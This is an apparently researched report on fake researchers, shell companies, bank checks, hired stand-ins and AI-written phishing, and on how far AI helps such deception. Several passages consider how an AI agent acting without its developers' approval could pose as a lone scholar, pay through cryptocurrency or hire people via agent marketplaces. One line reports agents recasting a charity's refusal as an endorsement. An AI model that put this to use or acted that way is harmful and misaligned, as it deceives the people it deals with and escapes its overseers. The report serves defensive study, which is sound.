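On January 21, 2026, arXiv tightened the rule that had stopped the fictional author. Until then, an email address from a reputable institution was enough for a first submission. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. The chair of arXiv's editorial council described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

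In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text with errors such as false references. Ars Technica (2026) reports that arXiv will also impose a permanent condition on their later submissions. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* cites a study that found nearly 150,000 nonexistent references in papers posted to preprint servers in 2025.

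The endorsement rule is probably the bigger obstacle for an invented researcher, who must now persuade a real specialist to vouch for a stranger. A ban mostly deters people with a reputation to lose. It also catches only visible carelessness and, as The Next Web points out, will miss fluent papers with fabricated data.

Journals face invented reviewers as well as invented authors. The *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Authors* warns that some reviewers suggested by authors may be members of paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) using fictitious email addresses. Such a reviewer needs to deceive only one editor, usually with a single favorable report. ALPSP, an association of publishers, says that paper mills increasingly sell citations, possibly because authors can now get AI to write the papers.

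Researcher identifiers could become more useful if someone checked who registers for them. Monperrus and colleagues suggest reserving ORCID, a widely used registry of researchers, for humans, but note that this would require stronger authentication to keep out fake profiles.

### Researchers compared with employers

A fake researcher is probably easier to sustain than a fake employer, as long as the researcher asks for little. Scholars often answer questions from strangers, comment on drafts and write papers with people they have never met, without expecting payment. A researcher can also plausibly work alone, with no colleagues who could contradict the story. Yeo had to pay for his reports, which requires a source of money. Wired caught Blanchard through her requests for money. An invented researcher who only asks to read a draft avoids both problems.

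A disadvantage of inventing a researcher is that the targets are often specialists. One magazine editor told Tobitt about another doubtful freelancer, whose well-written article contained several impossible claims. The editor knew the subject well and so spotted them immediately. In a small field, people may also ask who supervised the newcomer's doctorate, and they can easily check the answer with the supervisor. Presenting the person as an independent researcher avoids that question but removes much of the reason to trust them with confidential data.

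An invented institute is harder to sustain than a lone scholar. It needs several researchers with separate histories and a believable source of funds.

A lone researcher is probably the most practical persona for an AI agent, since nearly all of a researcher's visible work is text. Humans chose Rachel So's name and field and published her papers, so her case doesn't show that an agent could do this alone. She also never worked with anyone. Neither experiment tested whether an invented scholar could get through a real collaboration, which would involve months of questions about data and methods, and probably a request for a video call.

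## Company registration, bank accounts and payment

An independent researcher can work without a company, but a consultancy that promises to pay for reports usually needs one, along with a bank account. A registration, an account and a payment all suggest that an outsider has checked the firm, though the amount of checking varies widely.

Such checks should ultimately identify the beneficial owner, the person who owns or controls the company. The beneficial owner may not be the director and is often not the person who fills in the forms, so even a thorough check can identify the wrong person.

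| | What it shows | Whom it should identify | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Somebody filed the papers, so the company legally exists | Directors or organizers, and in some countries the beneficial owner | Whether the names are real, if nobody checks them |
| Bank account | A bank accepted the company as a customer | The beneficial owner and whoever operates the account | Whether the named owner acts for somebody else |
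| Payment received | The sender has money and access to an account | The account holder | Where the money came from and what the sender really wants |

### Blocknovas and Softglide

Incorporation does not seem to be a serious obstacle. In April 2025, Reuters reported that North Korean hackers had set up two companies in the United States, Blocknovas LLC in New Mexico and Softglide LLC in New York, even though sanctions forbid them to own companies there. The security company Silent Push attributed the two companies to part of the Lazarus Group, a hacking team within North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency.

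Reuters couldn't locate the people named in the registration documents. Blocknovas gave an address in South Carolina that looks like an empty lot on Google Maps, and a small tax office in Buffalo appears to have registered Softglide. The New Mexico secretary of state's office said the filing complied with state law and used a registered agent, a local contact who accepts official mail for a company. The office added that "there would be no way our office would know its connection to North Korea."

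The fronts advertised jobs to cryptocurrency developers and, during the hiring process, infected applicants' computers with malware that could steal passwords. Silent Push confirmed several victims of Blocknovas. The FBI seized Blocknovas's web domain on the day the Reuters story appeared.

It isn't clear how much the registrations helped. A third front in the same campaign, Angeloper Agency, doesn't appear to have been registered in the US. Blocknovas was by far the most active of the three, but possibly for reasons other than its registration. A Silent Push analyst called the case a rare example of North Korean hackers managing to set up legal entities in the United States. Such cases may be rare because job applicants seldom look up an employer's registration, so a front has little reason to register.

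According to Hogan Lovells' *North Korea-linked threat actors falsified companies*, Blocknovas claimed to have 14 staff, most of them apparently fake, and to have been in business before it was registered. The hackers used AI to make profile pictures for fake employees, as Silent Push's *Contagious Interview* also notes. But they registered the companies using false names and addresses, which was possible long before generative AI.

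### Global Shell Games

Around 2010, Findley, Nielson and Sharman began testing how easy it is to set up a company confidentially, as described in *Global Shell Games*. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers, firms that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. Under the standards of the FATF, the international body against money laundering, the providers should have identified their customers. The researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

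Of the providers' replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity document at all. Both percentages count refusals as replies, so they understate how often willing providers skipped the check. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,034 replies that offered a company, of which 616, or about 30%, required no identification.

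The researchers randomly varied the emails to see whether riskier customers got more scrutiny. In the basic version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption. In the corruption version, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version, he came from a country associated with terrorism and consulted for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules or possible penalties, or offered extra money for confidentiality. The table covers the international sample, which included only a few US providers. Its last column is calculated from the researchers' counts.

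| Version of the email | Emails sent | No reply | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | Asked for certified ID, among replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 1,118 | 45% | 8.7% | 18.9% | 34% |
| Corruption | 429 | 54% | 8.9% | 15.2% | 33% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58% | 5.4% | 15.3% | 37% |
| FATF rules | 391 | 49% | 9.0% | 16.9% | 33% |
| Penalties | 383 | 50% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 32% |
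| Extra money | 381 | 50% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 28% |

The apparent terrorist financier had a harder time than the others but still received 23 offers that required no identification. Providers seem to have treated the corruption-risk customer and the basic one alike, which is a failure because the FATF's rules call for closer checks on the riskier customer. The researchers stress that, as a share of emails sent, providers asked the corruption-risk customer for certified documents less often, but this is mostly because fewer providers answered him. Among those who did, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points before rounding.

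Many providers never replied, which could have been a discreet way to turn away a suspicious customer. To test this, the researchers sent these providers a harmless question under a different name. About nine in ten ignored that too, so most of them were probably not silent because the first request looked risky.

Providers in developed countries were the most likely to offer an untraceable company. A customer would have had to approach about 8 of them to get one offer, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 25 in tax havens. In a separate sample of 1,722 US providers, 77% of emails got no reply, but in 41.5% of the replies the provider required no identification. Providers asked for a certified document in only ten replies. *Anonymous shell companies*, a later analysis by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found less compliance in rich countries, but it comes largely from the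 same team, so it isn't an independent confirmation.

When the researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, the share of emails that brought an offer without identification rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The researchers call the comparison tentative because they contacted a different set of providers, but it provides no evidence that a decade of new rules had made untraceable companies harder to get.

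An important limit of the experiment is that the researchers asked for offers but never bought a company. Some providers who said they needed nothing might have asked for a passport before filing the papers.

Registration can also be slow. For a later experiment, described in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), Findley, Nielson and Sharman legally formed companies in several countries under their own names. After two years, they were still trying to form one in Pakistan. Such delays matter little to people who can register elsewhere, unless their cover story requires a company in that country.

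Incorporation was therefore easy in many places through 2021, and it was still easy in at least parts of the United States shortly before the Blocknovas story in 2025. AI didn't make the providers and registries in these cases lax, though a language model might save somebody an hour of paperwork.

### Britain and the United States change their rules

Company owners in Britain had to declare themselves on the company register, but nobody used to check what they wrote. Findley and Gullo's paper mentions entries for a "Mr XXXXXX" and for a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven".

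On November 18, 2025, identity checks became mandatory at Companies House, which keeps the UK company register. New directors must now prove who they are before taking up the role, and existing directors had up to a year to do so. The rules also cover "people with significant control", the British term for those who own or control a company. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) explains that they must use photo identification such as a passport.

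A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or about 83% of those on the register. These are company roles rather than people, since one person can hold several directorships, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026).

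Companies House also says better detection stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations. This is the figure most relevant to fronts, but it doesn't show how many of the companies would have been fronts or whether the same people tried again.

The first convictions for ignoring the checks are less relevant. In September 2026, a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307. Two had continued to act as directors before completing verification, and the third had let one of them act unverified. Nothing in Mondaq's account suggests any of the three was hiding their identity. Someone running a front would probably regard such fines as a minor expense, though using a false identity could bring much more serious charges.

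A verified director is stronger evidence that a company is real if few fronts can get one, but nobody knows how many do. Suppose half of fronts have a verified director, compared with 88% of real companies. An official who thinks there is a 20% chance that a firm is fake would lower that to about 12% on learning that its director is verified. If only one front in ten has a verified director, the chance would fall to about 3%.

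Even a perfect identity check would establish only that a real person holds the role. Yeo, the doctoral student who recruited for Chinese intelligence, could have passed it with his own passport. The check is a much larger obstacle for someone trying to register an invented person, and for an AI agent, which would need a human to take the role.

The United States, by contrast, loosened its disclosure rules. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, many companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States, including those with foreign owners. Only companies formed abroad that registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and even they didn't have to name American owners. FinCEN made the change through an interim rule, which takes effect before the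 agency has finished consulting the public.

The exemption makes little difference to job applicants, because the reports were never public. It mainly affects investigators, who could have compared a company's reported owner with its bank records. The old rule probably would not have stopped Blocknovas, whose founders had already lied to New Mexico and could have lied to FinCEN too. But a second false filing would have given investigators another document to trace and prosecutors another offense to charge.

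### What a bank checks

Banks have more reason than registries to care who their customers are, because regulators can fine them heavily for serving criminals. Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. For a company, the FATF's standards call for proof that it exists, a copy of its bylaws, its registered address and proof of the beneficial owner's identity.

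The last item is the hardest because a passport shows who somebody is, but not that he owns the company. Findley and colleagues (2021) point out that a bank therefore has to check both the person and the person's relationship to the company. Otherwise a director or assistant can present a genuine passport while the owner stays unknown.

ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers set up 12 companies with very different risk profiles and asked about 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms for corporate accounts. It reports that about a third of the responses asking for identification didn't specify that it had to be the beneficial owner's. A front could satisfy such a request without a forged passport, because any willing representative could send a real one.

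Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) found in *Banking bad?* that the banks also barely distinguished between risky and harmless companies. Banks refused slightly more often when a company showed signs of terrorism risk or demanded secrecy. The companies' stated revenue, which ranged from $500,000 to $30 million, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that bank employees follow fixed routines instead of judging each customer.

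The experiment shows that many banks don't look more closely at a suspicious company, but not how many would open an account for an invented owner. The companies legally existed, and the researchers wrote under their real names and gave truthful information, so the banks had no false identity to detect. The results also concern only email replies, and only 22.7% of the emails to banks received one. A bank that answers an inquiry may still reject the application once it sees the documents.

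AI is more useful for deceiving a bank than a registry that checks nothing, because banks ask for documents and often for a photo or video of the customer. In November 2024, FinCEN warned financial institutions about deepfakes used to get past these checks. It had seen an increase in reports of suspected cases in 2023 and 2024, many involving identity documents with altered or AI-generated pictures. Criminals had opened some accounts with these fake identities and used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds.

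The warning shows that some of these attempts worked. It doesn't give a success rate, because banks report only what they notice, and a rise in reports could partly reflect banks paying more attention. Banks often found the false documents when they rechecked the account-opening papers, so an account that passes the first check may not stay open.

Business accounts also involve documents that are easier to fake than a passport, such as financial statements. The three loan reviewers let most of the AI-altered files through, which suggests that a quick look at such documents offers little protection. A bank can also ask another institution to confirm a statement, a check that doesn't depend on how convincing the document looks.

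### Collecting money and paying it out

A fraudulent shop and a fake consultancy both need a way to move money, but the shop's task is easier. Its victims supply the funds, and its account has to work only until somebody complains, when the people behind it can abandon it. Even so, a front that collects money from victims has to move it quickly. In the Singapore case that resembled the Arup fraud, police froze the payment two days after the victim sent it.

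An intelligence service can easily fund a front's payments. Yeo's known payments to his recruits came to a few thousand dollars, which a criminal group or even a single person could also afford. The larger difficulty is that each payment connects the front to somebody's account. The recipient's bank generally sees the sender's name, and if the money comes from an unrelated person or company, the recipient can ask why. Both banks also keep records. Prosecutors later cited Yeo's payment to the Army officer's wife.

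Regular employment creates more records. An employer normally has to register with the tax authorities, withhold tax and report wages. If it doesn't, its employees won't get the tax forms they expect, or they may declare income from an employer the tax office has no record of. A front can avoid payroll by hiring freelancers, as the fake consultancies do. But freelancers also have to declare what they earn, and officials with security clearances may have to report outside work or payments from abroad. A recipient who hides the money has broken rules himself, which gives him a reason not to complain and gives the front leverage over him.

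A front that pays people for months also faces repeated scrutiny, because banks monitor accounts after opening them. Suppose, for illustration, that each payment has an independent 1% chance of prompting a question the front can't answer. The 15 transfers in the Arup fraud would have had a 14% chance of prompting at least one. A front that pays ten consultants every month makes 120 payments in a year, and its chance would be about 70%. Real payments aren't independent, because a bank that has accepted the same payment five times may not look closely at the sixth. A few small payments, like Yeo's, may never attract attention.

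A front can also promise money it cannot pay, as VAGue Focus may have done when it offered $2,000 an hour. This works until the first invoice is due, and by then the target may already have answered the questions. A careful consultant can ask for part of the fee in advance, and a front without funds or a bank account will have to make excuses for not paying.

Getting paid is good evidence that a client is not a swindler, who wants to take money, not give it, but it is almost no evidence that the client is not an intelligence front, which pays to keep its sources working. If 95% of honest clients and 90% of intelligence fronts pay the first invoice on time, a prompt payment barely changes the odds that a client is a front rather than honest.

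AI helps little with any of this. An agent can write invoices, keep a payment schedule, and operate an account that somebody has given it. Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, had a company credit card because Andon Labs, a real company with real owners, provided it. An agent acting without its developers' approval would first need money, and then either a person to open an account for it, such as a [hired account holder](#), or a way to pay without a bank.

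### How far cryptocurrency helps

Cryptocurrency is the obvious way to pay without a bank. A program can send money from a digital wallet, and for many wallets nobody checks who the owner is. This removes the largest obstacle for an AI agent that already has funds. The recipient also sees a string of characters instead of the sender's name.

Cryptocurrency payments can be traced. Most cryptocurrencies record every transaction on a public ledger, so an investigator who connects one payment to the front can follow others from the same wallet, even years later. Recipients who want to exchange the money for dollars usually go through a company that has to check its customers' identities, and the recipient then has to explain the payment.

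Many people are also suspicious of offers to pay in cryptocurrency, but how suspicious they should be depends on the business. Suppose 2% of genuine policy consultancies and 40% of fake ones make such an offer. The offer is then 20 times as likely to come from a fake consultancy as from a genuine one, and it would raise a 20% chance that the firm is fake to about 83%. If perhaps 50% of real firms and 80% of fake ones that claim to develop cryptocurrency software made the same offer, the chance would rise only to about 29%. Blocknovas recruited in an industry where applicants would hardly have found payment in cryptocurrency strange. A former State Department official who gets the same offer from a think tank has good reason to ask why it can't pay through a bank.

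## Offices, in-person meetings and hired stand-ins

An AI agent that holds cryptocurrency can pay people without a bank, but it can't meet them in person. Anyone who doubts a firm can ask to visit its office or meet its director, and the firm then needs a real place or a real person.

Someone who turns up to an in-person meeting has to look like the photographs on the website and the face on earlier calls, and software can't change his face as it can on a video call. He also risks being recognized later or arrested. Law enforcement caught Yeo when he flew to the United States to see the Army officer, a risk that the hackers who wrote in Representative Moolenaar's name didn't take.

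But a meeting shows only that somebody was willing to come. Yeo's earlier meetings with the officer hadn't revealed whom he worked for.

### An address, one meeting, a daily presence

A front organization can easily supply an address as long as nobody visits it. Reuters found a vacant field at Wavemax's address. A front with a little money could rent a real office, and someone making a short visit would find a door with the right name on it. The visitor would learn more from the landlord or the neighbors, who don't work for the firm and know how long it has been there.

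A single meeting requires someone who knows the firm's story well enough to answer questions for an hour or two. It can happen in a café, so the front doesn't need an office for it.

Maintaining a physical presence for months is much harder. A client who has met the director expects to see the same man next time, so the front can't send whoever is available. Landlords and neighbors also get to know him, and any of them could describe him later. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, depended on Andon Labs for its ongoing physical presence.

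An intelligence service can meet all these demands with its own people. An AI agent can't, and neither can operators who are unable to travel, so their main option is to use a stand-in, a real person who acts for the front in the physical world, knowingly or not.

### Hosts for North Korean workers

The best-documented stand-ins have helped North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false identities. Those workers pose as employees, not organizations, but they have a similar problem because their employers think they live in the United States and send their laptops to an American address.

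Christina Chapman kept such laptops at her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona, so the work seemed to be done there. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme used 68 stolen American identities, reached 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad and received the workers' wages in her own bank accounts. In July 2025, a federal court sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

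*An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that Chapman worked for the scheme for three years and at one point hired two assistants. Her fees came to $176,850, about 1% of the $17.1 million. She told the FBI she didn't know North Korea was involved. That may be true, but she pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, so she can't have thought the work was honest.

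Chapman didn't have to look like anyone else to host a laptop. The workers also tried and failed to get jobs at two federal agencies, which WYSU (2025) names as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service. Neither the IRS nor WYSU explains why they failed. One possible reason is that federal agencies usually fingerprint new employees, which requires someone to appear in person.

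Other stand-ins did appear in person. The Justice Department describes three Americans who let overseas workers apply for jobs in their names. The workers passed employers' checks that included video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and they used bank accounts in the Americans' names to receive their pay. Two of the Americans took drug tests for the workers, according to The Record. One of the three, an active-duty soldier, received $51,397, and the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Their combined payments were about 5% of the $1.28 million the workers earned.

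Fingerprinting does little to stop this arrangement, because a willing person can give their own name and fingerprints. A front could pass a bank's identity check the same way, by hiring someone to hold the account.

Stand-ins also give investigators a physical place to search. Agents who searched Chapman's home in October 2023 found more than 90 computers. She had labeled each laptop with the company that sent it and the identity that went with it, which helped the agents understand the scheme. In June 2025, the Justice Department announced actions in 16 states that yielded about 200 more computers. Hosts like Chapman were evidently not rare, though nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

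### Errands for strangers

Some operations use a stand-in only once. In March 2024, several men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organizer, Dylan Earl, had taken the job over Telegram from people linked to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. British courts convicted the men in 2025, but their Russian contacts remained beyond the reach of British authorities. European authorities have described other cases in which Russian handlers recruited people online for a single act of sabotage or surveillance.

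These cases show that strangers will do things as serious as arson for someone they know only from messages. They are weaker evidence about fronts, because a front's hired stand-in may have to answer a client's questions or come back the following month, and an arsonist doesn't.

### Marketplaces where AI agents can hire people

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to search for people, post tasks and pay for work on a marketplace built for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that hiring people this way lets an agent act in the physical world, and notes that the marketplace's advertised tasks include attending an in-person meeting.

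The marketplace displays more than 800,000 profiles, but Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* points out that this number doesn't show how many people have earned anything. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examines 303 listings that were public on February 20, 2026. The preprint says requesters had filled 0.8% of the places, but its own count of 295 filled places out of 12,049 gives 2.4%.

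It is also unclear how many of the requesters were AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 32.7% of the listings came through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, but one account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which looks automated. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found a much lower share in May, when 676 of 779 tasks were labeled as coming from human requesters and 72 as coming from an agent or bot. Those 72 tasks were posted under 20 names.

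The second figure may be too low. All 99 of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar traced to software channels carried the "human" label, so the label doesn't distinguish a person from a program, and workers can't tell which is hiring them. Still, the marketplace's founder says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings. None of the four registered workers who spoke to Pérez Colomé's newspaper had received a job from an AI, according to iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*. A reporter whose account appeared in Ars Technica (2026) worked on the marketplace for two days in February and earned nothing.

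There is little evidence that AI agents regularly hire people this way. The rival marketplaces that YeckehZaare searched were nearly empty. But the computer scientist Michael Wellman says in The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks* that an agent doesn't need a special marketplace, because people can use AI to hire help on any website. Some companies that sell AI assistants already pass phone calls and other difficult tasks to human workers, according to Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*.

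A few of the listings show how little explanation people need to take a job. One offered €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. Someone did it, though the listing gave no reason. Another requester offered $60 an hour for a native English speaker to take someone else's place in job interviews and daily work meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". A related listing from the same requester drew 72 applications. Some applicants may not have read it closely, but the response suggests that even a plainly deceptive job can attract candidates.

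Clubic reports that the marketplace's terms make the client behind an agent responsible for what the agent does and for paying the people it hires. An agent acting without its developers' approval would have no client willing to accept that responsibility. It could claim to have one, and the worker probably couldn't check.

### What a stand-in costs the front

Somebody has to find a stand-in, pay him and tell him what to do. He may ask what the job is for or report it, and he can later describe how the front hired him. How serious these problems are depends a lot on what he knows.

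| | Knows the purpose | Thinks the job is genuine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruitment | The offer itself may expose the front | The front can advertise an ordinary job |
| Questions at a meeting | Can improvise to protect the story | Knows only what the front has told him |
| Reporting the front | Risks incriminating himself | Has little to lose once he is suspicious |
| After an arrest | May trade what he knows for a lighter sentence | Can hand over messages and payment records |

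Many stand-ins know only part of the scheme. Chapman knew that the identities were false but said she didn't know whom the scheme served. If so, this suited the people running it, because she had reason to keep quiet but couldn't have identified the North Korean government as the beneficiary.

Two of the three Americans who lent their names got only a few thousand dollars each, even though they knew they were breaking the law. A front probably has more trouble finding a reliable stand-in than paying one.

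A sincere employee could be the most convincing stand-in. If a front hires a real office manager who believes in the firm, he isn't lying when he describes it, so nothing in his manner will look wrong. The man who posted RiverMerge's job advertisements might have seemed genuine to anyone who met him. A visitor would learn more by asking what the employee has seen for himself than by judging his manner. For example, the visitor could ask whether he has ever met his boss or a client, since somebody in a real firm with an office usually has.

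An AI agent that used an unwitting stand-in would have to deceive both the stand-in and the target. The Village agents that turned a charity's refusal into an endorsement had trouble keeping their story consistent, and this agent would also need the stand-in to repeat its story correctly to someone who could ask anything. The agent could reduce the risk by giving the stand-in a very small task, such as collecting a letter, but that would add very little to the firm's credibility.

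### The return of in-person interviews

Some employers have responded to fake applicants and AI-assisted cheating by bringing back in-person interviews. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Google, Cisco and McKinsey were among them. A technology recruiter told the newspaper that 30% of its clients wanted in-person interviews, up from 5% in 2024. In a Gartner survey of 3,000 job candidates in 2025, 6% admitted to interview fraud, which included posing as someone else or having someone pose as them.

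Gartner sells advice to HR departments, and recruiters can sell their vetting to worried employers, so both benefit if the problem seems large. But candidates may not admit to fraud in a survey, so the 6% could be too low. The return to in-person interviews isn't a good measure of fake identities either, because many employers mainly want to stop real candidates from using AI to answer interview questions.

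An in-person interview would stop a worker in North Korea who depends on a face swap. He could still send a stand-in, but the stand-in would have to answer the technical questions himself, and the interviewers might later notice a different face on video calls. An in-person interview is therefore much harder for a stand-in than a drug test.

Insisting on an in-person meeting helps employers more than the people a fake employer approaches. A company can make every applicant come to its office. An applicant who insists on visiting the company first may worry about losing the job, and someone who has just been laid off is in a poor position to insist.

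### When a firm declines to meet

Many honest consultants never meet their clients, and a small firm abroad has good reason not to fly someone in to discuss a $300 article. A refusal to meet is therefore weak evidence by itself that a firm is fake. If half of genuine overseas consultancies would refuse, along with 95% of fakes that have nobody to send, a refusal would raise an official's estimate that a firm is fake from 20% to only about 32%. These percentages are illustrative, like those in the earlier examples.

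Refusing to meet is more suspicious if the firm claims to have an office in the official's own city. Perhaps 5% of real firms there would keep refusing a short meeting, compared with 90% of fakes. Repeated refusals would then raise the chance that the firm is fake from 20% to about 82%.

An in-person meeting is stronger evidence against some kinds of front than others. Suppose a consultancy has a 20% chance of being fake, and half of real consultancies would send someone to a meeting. If only 5% of fakes run from abroad or by an AI could do so, a meeting would lower the chance of that kind of fake to about 2%. An intelligence service may be keener to meet than a real client, since a meeting helps it judge and win over a source. If 60% of its fronts would agree to meet, a meeting would instead raise the chance slightly, from 20% to 23%.

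Months of good remote work don't prove a worker's identity either. In PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires* (2026), an adviser at Google's threat intelligence group recalls telling a client that one of its workers was a North Korean operative. The client asked whether he was completely sure, because the man was one of its best employees.

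## How much AI adds to success, scale and cost

AI lets a front send far more emails, but the front can still send only the people it has to meetings. How much AI helps depends on whether it lets the front approach more people, makes each approach cheaper, or makes each approach more likely to work. The first two usually go together, because cheaper emails let the same budget cover more people. The third is separate, so an AI that writes no better than a person could still make a front more productive by writing to a thousand people instead of ten.

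### The dispute over AI's effect

OpenAI has generally described AI's effects on these operations as modest. In October 2025, after disrupting more than 40 networks in about 20 months, it reported that offenders kept adding AI to methods they already used. One Chinese-speaking group that wrote phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware, mainly seemed to want "incremental efficiency". In February 2026, OpenAI added that AI-generated content didn't appear to decide an operation's results. Some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. In the Klub Romantis dating scam, targeted ads seem to have drawn in many victims.

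The FBI puts more weight on realism and scale. It says AI helps criminals make convincing profiles and conversations in large numbers, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*.

These positions are closer than they look, since a small saving on each email can pay for many more emails. OpenAI's comparison also can't show that AI made little difference, because the operations it compared all used AI. If AI had doubled every operation's audience, the popular accounts would still have done far better than the unpopular ones. The FBI's evidence has the same gap, because it comes from victims' complaints, which can't show how the same scam would have gone without AI. Phishing experiments can compare results with and without AI.

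### What phishing experiments found

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) emailed a link to 101 people recruited around universities, who expected targeted marketing. An ordinary phishing email got 12% of its recipients to click. Emails by human experts got 54%, as did emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself. When a person could correct the AI's work, 56% clicked.

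The tie between AI and the experts is uncertain. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. The tasks also differed, since the experts sent everyone the same invitation to join a research project, while the AI tailored each email to the recipient's work. Still, AI had apparently improved. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, GPT-4's emails got at most 44% of people to click, while emails by people trained in persuasion got up to 79%. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) republished the newer results in a journal, but the emails date from 2024.

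A much larger test found lower rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 addresses at a German university. For the personalized emails, their software started with only an email address, searched the web for the person, summarized what it found and wrote a message. A senior researcher wrote another 100 emails from the same kind of information, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The last column of the table shows the cost or work per email divided by the click rate.

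| Email | Recipients who clicked | Cost or work per email | Cost or work per click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General, by a person | 4.1% | One text for everyone | Close to nothing |
| General, by AI | 3.7% | One text for everyone | Close to nothing |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% | Under $0.03 | About $0.30 |
| Personalized by a person | 24.2% | 7 minutes | About 29 minutes |

AI wrote a general email no better than a person did, but it could personalize thousands of emails, which would have taken the researcher weeks. The researcher's emails worked more than twice as well as the AI's, though that result comes from one expert writing to 100 people.

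Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates its effect, because the personalized emails went only to people with information about them online, who seem to click more often anyway. When such people got a general email, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the email and how much the software had found about them. Those groups averaged about 5.9%, so personalization may have raised the rate by roughly 70%.

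It also worked worst on the people with the most information online. Only 6.3% of them clicked, compared with more than 12% of the others. The researchers found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased more and kept fewer personal details. Officials and established scholars, whom a front might want to reach, often have a lot of information online.

The click rates were probably lower because the researchers used small models that ran on their own computers, and because the university had trained its staff and warned them that a phishing exercise was coming. But the university also let the emails bypass its spam filter. This may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

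Recipients can also use AI to detect scams. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 97% of 363 phishing emails in the study by Heiding and colleagues. It raised no false alarms on the 18 genuine emails in the test, but with so few emails, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it for scams.

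Other studies measure people's opinions of an email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic than real phishing samples (4.17 against 3.77). These ratings don't show what people would do with the same email in a busy inbox, so the click rates are better evidence.

Even a click is a long way from what a fake consultancy needs, which is a reply and then weeks of cooperation.

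### What a deceptive email earns

Heiding and colleagues also estimated the profits from phishing. In their model, the expected revenue from one email is

m × p × q

where m is the money from a successful deception, p is the chance that the recipient clicks, and q is the chance that a click leads to money. They took $136 for m from an industry estimate. They found no credible figure for q, so they borrowed 2.35%, the median rate at which clicks turn into sales in ordinary marketing. An AI-written email then brings in

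$136 × 0.538 × 0.0235 ≈ $1.72

In this model, AI's advantage over an expert comes entirely from cheaper emails. An expert's email brings in $1.73, practically the same as an AI's, but the model allows 30 minutes for the expert's email and one minute for the AI's. With labor costed at an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, the expert loses about $2 an hour and the AI user makes about $95.

The researchers acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which is most of the work for a front. By their figures, the AI user's profit disappears once each click takes more than about 32 minutes of human attention, and Yeo spent far longer than that on his recruits.

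An intelligence service can afford long conversations, since it probably values a source at much more than $136. But it gains little from cheaper emails. The researchers needed about 34 minutes to research and write one tailored email by hand, which costs about $3 at the Russian wage. Saving $3 per email matters far more to a criminal who writes to 100,000 people than to a service targeting one official.

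The researchers estimate that building the AI tool also costs about $16,000, and that a criminal would have to email about 10,000 people to earn this back. Judging by the German estimate of Beijing's approaches on LinkedIn, some espionage campaigns are that large, but a front interested in one weapons program would not have that many people to contact.

### Why rising losses don't measure AI's effect

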